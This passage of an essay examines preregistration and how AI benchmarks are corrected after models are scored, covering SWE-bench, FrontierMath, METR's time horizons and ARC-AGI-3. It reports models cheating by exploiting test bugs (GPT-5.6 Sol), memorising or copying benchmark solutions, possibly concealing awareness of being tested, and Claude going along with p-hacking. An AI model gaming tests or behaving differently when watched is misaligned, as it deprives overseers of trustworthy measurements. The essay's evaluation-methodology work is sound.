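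The strictest form of preregistration is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

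A gap this large is hard to explain unless ordinary journals are publishing too many positive results. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fixing the analysis in advance. A journal that accepts a paper before the results are known can't reject it for being negative, and Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from both this and fewer false positives. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of.

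The evidence for registration without journal review is weaker. When psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others had positive results. But the preregistered studies had larger samples. Planning ahead may therefore improve a study's design even if it doesn't stop researchers from selecting results.

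People can also claim to have registered an analysis when they haven't. A 2023 paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported that 16 new findings in the social sciences had replicated at a rate of 86%, and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. Its coauthors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its *Retraction Note* said that the measures and analyses behind the main claim had not been preregistered, although the paper said they had, and that the researchers had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data.

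The critics Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) that the project had originally registered a different hypothesis, that effects might shrink merely because scientists had studied them. The data didn't support this, and most of the results of that test ended up in a supplement.

The case shows that preregistration can help but is not a guarantee. The critics could prove that the question had changed because the original plan was still on file. But people had to compare the plan with the paper, and this happened late. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, recalls in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that two earlier reviewers had complained about missing details of the pilot studies. The journal's investigation alone took more than seven months. If the firm registers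 its procedure, it should also ask someone to check the final report against the registered version.

### The case against preregistration

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration can't rescue a study based on a poor theory. If a theory doesn't clearly imply a prediction, writing the prediction down beforehand doesn't change that. The firm's invoice test had been in a dated file since March, but that didn't make it a better test. Devezer and colleagues have also challenged the idea that researchers can never properly use the same data twice, and Mayo's example of the exam average suggests that researchers sometimes can.

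A defender can accept both points, since a plan can stop people from choosing a test by its result even if it doesn't make the test good. But people may still treat registration as a mark of quality. A regulator who sees that the firm followed its registered plan exactly may not ask whether the hidden tests were sound.

Rubin (2024) goes further in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. Popper, whom reformers often cite, also wanted severe tests but measured severity differently from Mayo. On his measure, a test is severe if the hypothesis makes the evidence much more probable than background knowledge alone does. If background knowledge gives a result a probability of 0.2 and the hypothesis raises it to 0.8, the severity is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This number doesn't depend on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or how many others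 she tried. Popper trusted other scientists to criticise biased work, so he didn't require anyone to investigate how she had arrived at it.

Rubin is right that Popper's formula leaves no role for a date, but criticism from others works only if they know what to criticise. A reader who knows about all 14 comparisons can discount the lucky one. If the firm tells her about only one, she can't, and Popper's formula gives the same number in both cases. Registration is useful partly because outsiders can't otherwise be sure that they have seen every comparison. A firm that reliably published them all would have much less need to register them.

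Rubin's second argument is harder to answer, because it applies even on Mayo's account. Defenders often say that a registered plan is "a plan, not a prison", and that researchers may depart from it for good reasons. Suppose the firm's plan allows it to repair any faulty task it discovers in the results. It repaired four this time, but with other outputs it might have repaired none or ten. Nobody knows what those repairs would have been, so nobody can say how often a bad model would reach 80 under this procedure. Rubin concludes that a plan that allows such deviations is no more transparent about severity than no plan.

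This goes too far. Nobody can calculate an exact error rate for the firm's procedure, but if the firm publishes both the score under the March plan and the revised score, readers can see that the decision depends on four repairs and examine each one. Without the plan, they might never know about the score of 78. Rubin's argument does give the firm a good reason to decide in advance how it will deal with faults it can foresee, as drug trials do with planned adaptations.

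### Preregistration in AI evaluation

Researchers have been trying to bring preregistration into machine learning for several years. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes two attempts. In 2020, a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, began reviewing plans before there were results. In 2023, Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a simpler template for recording details such as the data, measures and comparison methods before researchers touch the test set.

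Preregistration "remains uncommon" in research on language processing, according to *TypedCSIP* (2026), which registered its final experiment in advance. Some researchers doubt that preregistration suits exploratory work. But several examples now show what people do with a plan once they have results.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study locked its whole specification before generating any data for the main test, because criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. If a criterion has a real flaw, the original file stays as it was, so any change remains visible.

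*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) registered a test of whether giving a transcription system background information, such as speakers' names, would reduce its errors, and found no detectable change. This could have been because the information never reached the system, so the researchers checked afterwards that it had. A plan doesn't show that it was carried out properly, so evaluators should make such checks whatever the result.

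*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful omissions in medical advice, departed from its registered plan and includes a table comparing the plan with what was done. The plan for one hypothesis was to exclude empty answers, but the study instead gave those from GPT-5.2 a harm score of 4. Under the original plan, five of the six models would have met the criterion, and GPT-5.2 would have narrowly missed it. The study also skipped a registered check of its automated scoring against physicians' judgements. Counting an empty answer as a harmful omission may be reasonable, but readers can judge this only because the paper reports both the original rule and the change.

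*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) set a stricter rule in its plan. After any recorded deviation, every claim in the study would be labelled "descriptive only", and the authors applied this rule to their own results. The rule is harsh, since a trivial deviation can downgrade a claim it had no bearing on. But it prevents the authors from deciding, after seeing the results, which deviations were trivial.

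The hardest problem for AI evaluation is that researchers can run a test before they register it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) disclosed in its registration that the researchers had already seen one model's scores on two of the benchmarks. The computing for the whole study cost less than five dollars. In a drug trial, recruiting patients takes so long that secretly running the trial first is almost impossible. With a model that is already available, a less honest team could run dozens of versions of a test in an afternoon, choose the one with the best results and register it as if they had not yet run it.

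Thomas and colleagues designed their method of registering for the next model to prevent this, since nobody can try out an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Before their registered experiment, they tested the idea on existing models. Across all 20 models they eventually used, a false result did not carry over to the next model in about 73% of cases on each of their two tasks. Within a single company's models, the share was lower but still at least 50%. The method therefore stops many false results but misses a substantial minority, especially when the next model closely resembles the last.

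It also answers a different question from the firm's. A researcher who wants to know whether peer reviewers use AI can wait for the next model, because she is only using the model as a tool. The firm wants to evaluate the model it has already built. It could finish writing its procedure before training ends, but its engineers could then train the model with the tests in mind. It would be safer to have an outside tester write the tasks and keep them secret until training is over.

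## Correcting faulty AI benchmarks after models have been scored

Keeping tasks secret until training is over stops a developer from training its model on them, but it doesn't help if the tasks are faulty. In 2026, OpenAI and two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, each found serious faults in benchmarks they had already used to score models. Like the firm whose engineer found four faulty tasks, they had to decide what to do about the old scores.

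### SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, comes from a reported issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the programmers' change. It must write a solution that passes the tests that accompanied that change, but it doesn't see these tests.

Because the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular solution, a different solution can fail them even if it works. OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

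OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the results of its audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests would work only if the solution contained a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, as the firm's invoice test did. The remaining seven had other faults.

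OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the description.

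The faulty tests accidentally helped to expose memorised solutions. A model that knows only the description would be unlikely to guess the name "edit_only", so a pass suggests that it learned the name elsewhere. If OpenAI had repaired the test in 2024, a memorised solution would still have passed, but nobody would have had this reason to suspect it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same, but it published no corrected scores for earlier models. OpenAI's reasons meet the independence condition, because anyone can compare a task's description with its tests without knowing which company's model would benefit. Retiring the benchmark was better than repairing it, since new tests can't undo a model's exposure to the solutions.

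### What happens when auditors examine only the failures

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 often failed them, so its audit excluded any problem whose test was so lax that o3 always passed it. The engineer's check of the firm's 22 failures had the same weakness.

The effect on a score can be large. The figures in this table are an illustration, not results that anyone reported. They assume that a model solves 400 of the 500 problems and that all 82 flawed problems are among its failures:

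| | Passes | Problems counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| After removing the 82 flawed problems | 400 | 418 | 95.7% |
| After also counting 20 unearned passes as failures | 380 | 418 | 90.9% |

A company that required a score of 95% would release the model if its auditors checked only the failures, but not if they also found the 20 unearned passes.

Removing the problems also means assuming that the model would have done as well on sound versions of them as on the other 418. But o3 often failed these problems, so some may be hard as well as flawed. If the auditors repaired all 82 and the model then solved only half, it would pass 441 of 500, or 88.2%. Subtracting 20 unearned passes would lower its score to 84.2%.

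Real models solved some of the flawed problems. Suppose the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved were all among the 82 flawed problems, and that a model with 400 passes had solved the same 31. Dropping the 82 would then remove 31 of its passes, leaving 369 out of 418, or 88.3%.

The choice of problems could also favour one company. A rival's model might have failed a problem because the test was too strict, while o3 happened to write the solution that the test expected. The auditors would never have examined that problem, so the rival would not have got its point back. Rescoring every model with this audit would therefore have favoured models that tend to fail the same problems as o3. But OpenAI was retiring the benchmark, and the audit was sufficient for that because it showed that 16.4% of the benchmark was faulty even if the 362 unaudited problems had no faults.

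### SWE-bench Pro and the value of a random sample

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs that models had memorised solutions, but it gave no figures for faulty tests. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark, analysed with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

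The sample wasn't limited to failures, so the audit could find lax tests, which were one of the most common faults. One problem required code that let people register with an invitation instead of an email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another test rejected correct programs. It checked an operator that should return "true" when a value is not on a list, but it required "false" for a value that was not on the list.

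OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the problems, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems as possibly faulty. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 of these problems were faulty, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 faulty, or 34.1%.

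This audit looked for tests that passed wrong solutions as well as tests that failed correct ones. Lax tests were the fault the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, compared with only 4.1% for the agents. A company that relied on agents alone might therefore miss many of the unearned passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also passed by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, which had already led the company Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark from its rankings.

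But neither group reviewed the 445 problems that the filter hadn't flagged. The engineers judged 87% of the flagged problems faulty, either because the filter was accurate or because they expected to find faults. OpenAI could have found out which explanation was right by mixing in some randomly chosen unflagged problems without telling the engineers which ones they were. That would also have shown how many faults the filter missed.

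A random sample is good for estimating how common each kind of error is. In the illustration with 500 problems, auditors who drew 100 at random would expect to find about 16 of the 82 flawed problems and four of the 20 unearned passes. They would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 20. But if they found four, they could estimate the total only roughly, since the benchmark could plausibly contain as few as 10 unearned passes or as many as 40. They would also leave about 80% of the faults in the benchmark, in problems they had not checked.

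### FrontierMath's wrong answers

Random sampling also fails if the auditors can't recognise errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Mathematicians reviewed every problem. Further reviewers then checked a random subsample and found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. At the time, no leading model could solve more than 2% of the benchmark.

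In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch, which runs the benchmark, promised to publish new scores once people had checked these findings. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, leaving 338 problems.

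The benchmark had grown since 2024, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the difference between 5% and 42% is so large that the earlier reviewers probably missed many errors. When a problem takes a specialist days to solve, a reviewer may not have time to confirm the answer independently.

Correcting errors in FrontierMath should mostly raise scores. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at less than 1%. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses a point, while a model that makes a mistake is very unlikely to match the official answer unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author or has seen the answer. An audit that concentrated on failures would distort scores less here than in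 a coding benchmark, where a lax test can accept many different wrong programs.

Models' scores rose after the corrections and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that relays Epoch's announcements. Epoch calculated new scores for selected notable models and kept the first version of the benchmark available. This was better than simply withdrawing the old scores, because readers can see how much the errors mattered.

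Outsiders still have to take most of the corrections on trust, since Epoch AI has made only 12 of the benchmark's problems public. This matters because OpenAI, whose models Epoch scores, funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch discloses the arrangement, but outsiders can't check whether Epoch examined the problems that OpenAI's models failed more carefully than the other problems.

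### METR's new tasks

METR measures an AI model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73. It generally removed or revised a task because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing what the task intended. METR therefore corrected undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures.

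METR estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and published them beside the old ones. These are four of the results:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones.

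Repairing a scoring error lets METR measure the same thing more accurately, but adding 73 tasks without a strict rule for selecting them may slightly change what it measures. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" because it considers the new set better overall.

METR could separate the two effects by scoring models on the old set with only the repairs made, and then adding the new tasks. It was also moving to a new harness, and it tested that change separately by running five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. METR could also use the roughly 100 tasks it left unchanged to link the two versions, as the exam board did with its shared questions.

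METR couldn't rescore every model, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It had tested two older models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. Testers can therefore correct old scores only if they still have access to the models or have kept their answers.

### METR's correction to its statistics

METR's next correction concerned the way it calculates a time horizon from a model's results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation, which assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is:

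p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β measures how steeply the curve falls. Suppose h is 12 hours. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on three-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, the curve is flatter, and the model has that chance only on tasks of about 72 minutes.

METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve flatter than the results warranted. This affected the strongest models most, because METR had few tasks long enough for them to fail, so their time horizons depended heavily on the shape of the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR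 recorded the change in the log on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it is the only correction among the log's entries up to May 2026.

The penalty was a mistake, but METR also examined several choices that it considers reasonable and found that most alternatives would lower recent 50% time horizons further. In one experiment, it changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original estimate was higher because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

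Using only private tasks would have lowered the same model's time horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of public tasks where the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

METR published these alternatives without replacing its usual method. This seems wise, because choosing a method after seeing the results is risky. But the usual method isn't neutral just because METR chose it first. A version that gives every model the same β predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately. Before testing future models, METR could announce that it will use that version, and it could keep reporting the old calculation for comparison. Most of the alternatives give estimates within METR's stated margins of error, which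 often extend to half or double the original estimate.

### When a new rubric changes what a test measures

It is harder to tell a correction from a change in what a benchmark measures when evaluators mark answers with a rubric, a list of qualities and the marks for each. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played an AI tutor and a learner, and also judged the quality of their conversations. Some of the tutors were instructed to treat the learner as an autonomous subject, an idea from the philosopher Hegel. In the final evaluation, these tutors scored between 1.34 and 1.92 standard deviations higher, a large difference.

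Magee used Claude to build and run the evaluation, and admits that the first phase turned into an exhaustive search for results, or "p-hacking". Claude went along with this without suggesting any major correction. It drew up a plan to revise the study only after being told that the study needed correction. Evaluators who use AI to audit a benchmark should therefore not assume that the AI will object if they search selectively.

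Suppose a researcher evaluating an AI tutor finds a problem with her rubric after reading some early conversations. The rubric gives marks for checking whether the learner understands, but the judge has been awarding them for any question, including "Isn't history fascinating?" She changes the wording so that only questions about the lesson count. This is a correction, because the old marks were wrong by the rubric's own standard.

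The researcher then adds marks for treating the learner as an autonomous subject. A tutor instructed to treat learners this way can now gain marks just by following the instruction, even if its learners understand no more than before. The test previously measured how well the tutor taught, but now it partly measures whether the tutor behaves as the researcher's theory recommends. She may have good reasons to think this is part of good teaching, but she would need evidence beyond the higher scores. She should also mark all the old conversations with both the old and new rubrics and report the results separately.

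A useful way to tell whether a change corrects a benchmark or redefines what it measures is to ask whether someone who accepted the old definition would agree that the old marks were wrong. How far the scores move doesn't show this, because repairing a faulty hidden test can move a score by many points without changing what the benchmark measures, and adding a criterion can change what it measures even if the average score stays the same.

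### Making corrections that others can check

Hiding the models' identities from auditors can help prevent favouritism. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had its engineers judge each problem from the description, the tests and the original solution before they looked at any model's attempt. This made it less likely that a model's success or failure would influence them. But the filter that had already selected the problems relied partly on models' attempts, and hiding identities later can't undo any bias in that selection.

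Corrections can also bias scores downward. When METR measures a model, people and software look for runs in which it may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. A search for cheating will mostly find unearned passes, so on its own it would tend to lower scores. METR also looks for failures caused by the harness or by faulty tasks. Evaluators need to make both kinds of search, and ideally to decide in advance how much effort to put into each.

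*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for evaluators to release question-level data, including models' responses and the test conditions. With this data, outsiders could check the selection themselves. They could look for questions that strong models fail and weaker ones pass, which may have a wrong answer or an overly strict test. But scores alone won't reveal every fault, as Wainer found with the wrong answer key. If every model passes a lax test, for instance, the scores look the same as those for an easy question, so researchers have to read the responses to find the fault.

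Evaluators can also use saved responses to rescore models that no longer exist, provided that only the marking was wrong. If OpenAI changed the test that requires the name "get_annotation", it could run the new test on the saved solutions. If it instead added the name to the task description, the models would have to try again, because they had not received that instruction.

However, developers might train new models on whatever evaluators publish, as happened with SWE-bench. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats this risk as manageable. Evaluators could reduce it by showing current tasks only to outside auditors and publishing everything once the benchmark is retired.

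Publishing the old and new scores together is easier and carries no such risk. It prevents mistakes such as comparing GPT-5's new time horizon of 214 minutes with o3's old one of 94, which gives a gap of 120 minutes when the gap on the new tasks is 93. A company could still quote whichever score suits it, so the evaluator should say which version replaces the other. *Evaluation Cards* provides a place to record that a benchmark has been superseded, but using it is voluntary. The paper also found that 96.5% of the results it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the model's settings. So even an outsider with the corrected benchmark and access to the old model often couldn't repeat the original test closely enough to tell how much of a change in score came from the correction.

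## Results the written procedure did not foresee

Evaluators can get a result they never imagined even if their procedure contained no mistake, such as a wrong answer key, when they wrote it. The firm wrote in March that its model gets one attempt at each task. Suppose that in April the model starts five copies of itself, has each one write a program, and hands in the program that looks best. This could count as one attempt, because the firm received one program, or as five, because five copies tried the task. The firm didn't discuss this in March because nobody there knew of a model that could do it.

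### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that the definitions of most words for things in the world have gaps. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. The definition of gold doesn't settle whether this is gold, because nobody who wrote it had such a substance in mind. Chemists could add a clause about radiation, but the next strange substance might differ in some other way.

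Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over whether ordinary piles of sand count as heaps, though they could settle the matter by agreeing on a minimum number of grains. "Gold" causes no trouble in ordinary use, but a discovery could make it vague. He thought mathematics was different, since a description of a triangle that gives the lengths of its three sides is complete.

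The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it's unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that the rule's author couldn't have settled this in advance, because he didn't know which cases would come up and so hadn't fully decided what the rule was for. He wanted a quiet park and was thinking of cars. When a child arrives with her toy car, he has to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for her enjoyment, and he can't work that out from the word "vehicle".

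Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with the case of a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule should keep it out. A rule can therefore fail either because its words don't settle a case, as with the toy car, or because they settle it in a way its author would reject, as with the truck.

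Tests scored by software avoid the first problem. The firm's hidden tests return a pass or a fail for any program, so a finite rule can give a verdict on every case. A coin toss can also do this without measuring anything. The defensible claim is that no finite rule gives, for every case, a verdict that the people who wrote it would still accept as telling them what they wanted to know. The parcel program contained only the five answers that the hidden tests checked. It passed unambiguously, but the firm couldn't treat the pass as evidence of coding ability.

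### Three time horizons for one model

METR had a written rule for cheating. Under its standard method, a run in which the model cheats counts as a failure. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. If a model rarely cheats, the rule hardly affects its 50% time horizon. But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

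| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR discards those runs, and 80% if the cheating counts as success. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two treatments.

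Each way of scoring cheating assumes something different about what is being measured. If METR counts cheating as failure, it measures how reliably the model completes tasks within the rules. A customer would want to know this, but the score may underestimate what the model can do. A model that could have solved a task honestly, but cheated because that was quicker, gets the same mark as one that could not solve it.

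If METR counts cheating as success, it measures the ability to get a good score by any means. Someone worried about dangerous models might want to measure that ability. But the time horizon is based on how long a skilled person takes to do the work, and a shortcut past a week-long task may be no harder to find than one past a ten-minute task. The 270-hour figure therefore doesn't show that the model can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work.

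Discarding the runs assumes that the model's cheating has nothing to do with whether it could have solved the task. If the model in the example cheated only when it was stuck, all five discarded runs would otherwise have been failures, and 60% is far too high. To find out whether the model could have solved those tasks without cheating, METR would have to close the loopholes and run them again.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Those tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The lowest number depends on METR having caught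 the cheating, because any it missed counted as success. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed the model's score.

METR still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is a reasonable stopgap, but weaker evidence than a working test would have provided. METR couldn't detect a departure from the trend by relying on the trend, and some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, whose model it was judging.

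### What counts as a harness

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, led to a dispute more like the one over the toy car. When ARC Prize published it in March 2026, it said that its official ranking would not use a harness. In support of this policy, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness designed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with such a harness partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed it.

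No one can follow the policy literally, because some software has to show the model the game and return its moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the software that ARC Prize was using, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

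ARC Prize's reason for excluding harnesses didn't apply to these settings, since OpenAI hadn't designed them for the games. But the settings differ between companies, and ARC Prize also wanted to compare all models under the same conditions. Until July it could pursue both aims without ranking them. Chollet then made a distinction that wasn't in the original policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He accepted that this could make comparisons less equal, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

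ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the first. So Astra could learn the games, and much of its shortfall in the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had learned. ARC Prize could reply that knowing what to write down is part of learning, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

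ARC Prize now reports the scores from both harnesses and labels each one, which is better than choosing one because the harnesses measure different things. But readers can still wrongly compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%.

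### The April rescoring

ARC Prize had already changed how it scored the games. It scores a model on each level by dividing the number of moves a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result so that wasted moves lower the score more. At first it used the second-best human player for this comparison. If that player needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, the model got (10/20)², or 25%. ARC Prize switched to the median player on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If the median player needed 14 moves, the same model now gets (14/20)², or 49%.

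ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so a very efficient human run partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also noticed that a player could easily beat the human standard on every level but one and still finish below 100%, because each level's score was capped at 100%. It raised the cap to 115%.

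The new rules also applied to the launch results. In the March version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, at 0.37%. In the April version, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. When scores are this close to zero, small rule changes can easily reverse the order, so neither ranking meant much.

The change meets the independence condition, since anyone could see the problem with luck without knowing which model would benefit. But it went further than necessary, because ARC Prize could have repaired just the level affected by luck. By replacing the standard everywhere, it changed what a score of 100% meant, from matching one of the best players to matching a typical one. Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as "a human can", but doesn't specify which human. ARC Prize had to decide that after it saw how people played, and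 Astra's later score of 99.9% depends on the decision.

### Models that have learned the test

Even a procedure with no gaps depends on assumptions about the systems it tests, such as that nobody has prepared them for its particular tasks. To show what happens when this assumption fails, ARC Prize released a program that can't learn anything but scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore excludes scores on the public games from its official ranking.

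Private games can leak too, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies whose models it tests. It requires those companies not to keep the data, and it plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also tracks the gap between a model's scores on public and private games. According to its testing policy, if this gap narrows over time, the private games may have been exposed.

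To interpret the gap, though, testers have to know how large it would be for a model that had seen neither set. *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the private games used to test leading models. Suppose a model gets the same score on both sets. If the public games are easier, its private score is suspiciously high, and the private games may have leaked. If the public games are harder, its public score is suspiciously high, and the developer may have trained the model on them. No one could have settled in advance which reading is right, because that depends on how models and people who have seen neither set perform on both.

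### Models that recognise a test

Testers also assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. In one OpenAI training run reported in September 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

In 2026 the trend appeared to reverse. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model may detect tests less often, or it may detect them just as often but mention it less.

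The rate can't distinguish these explanations because it combines how often a model recognises a test with how often it then says so. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 20 of 100 tests. It may have recognised 20 and mentioned all of them, or recognised 80 and mentioned a quarter. If its successor mentions only five, it may have recognised only five, or it may still recognise 80 and mention far fewer of them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. This is some evidence against the more comforting explanation, that the model recognises fewer tests, though METR used different tasks.

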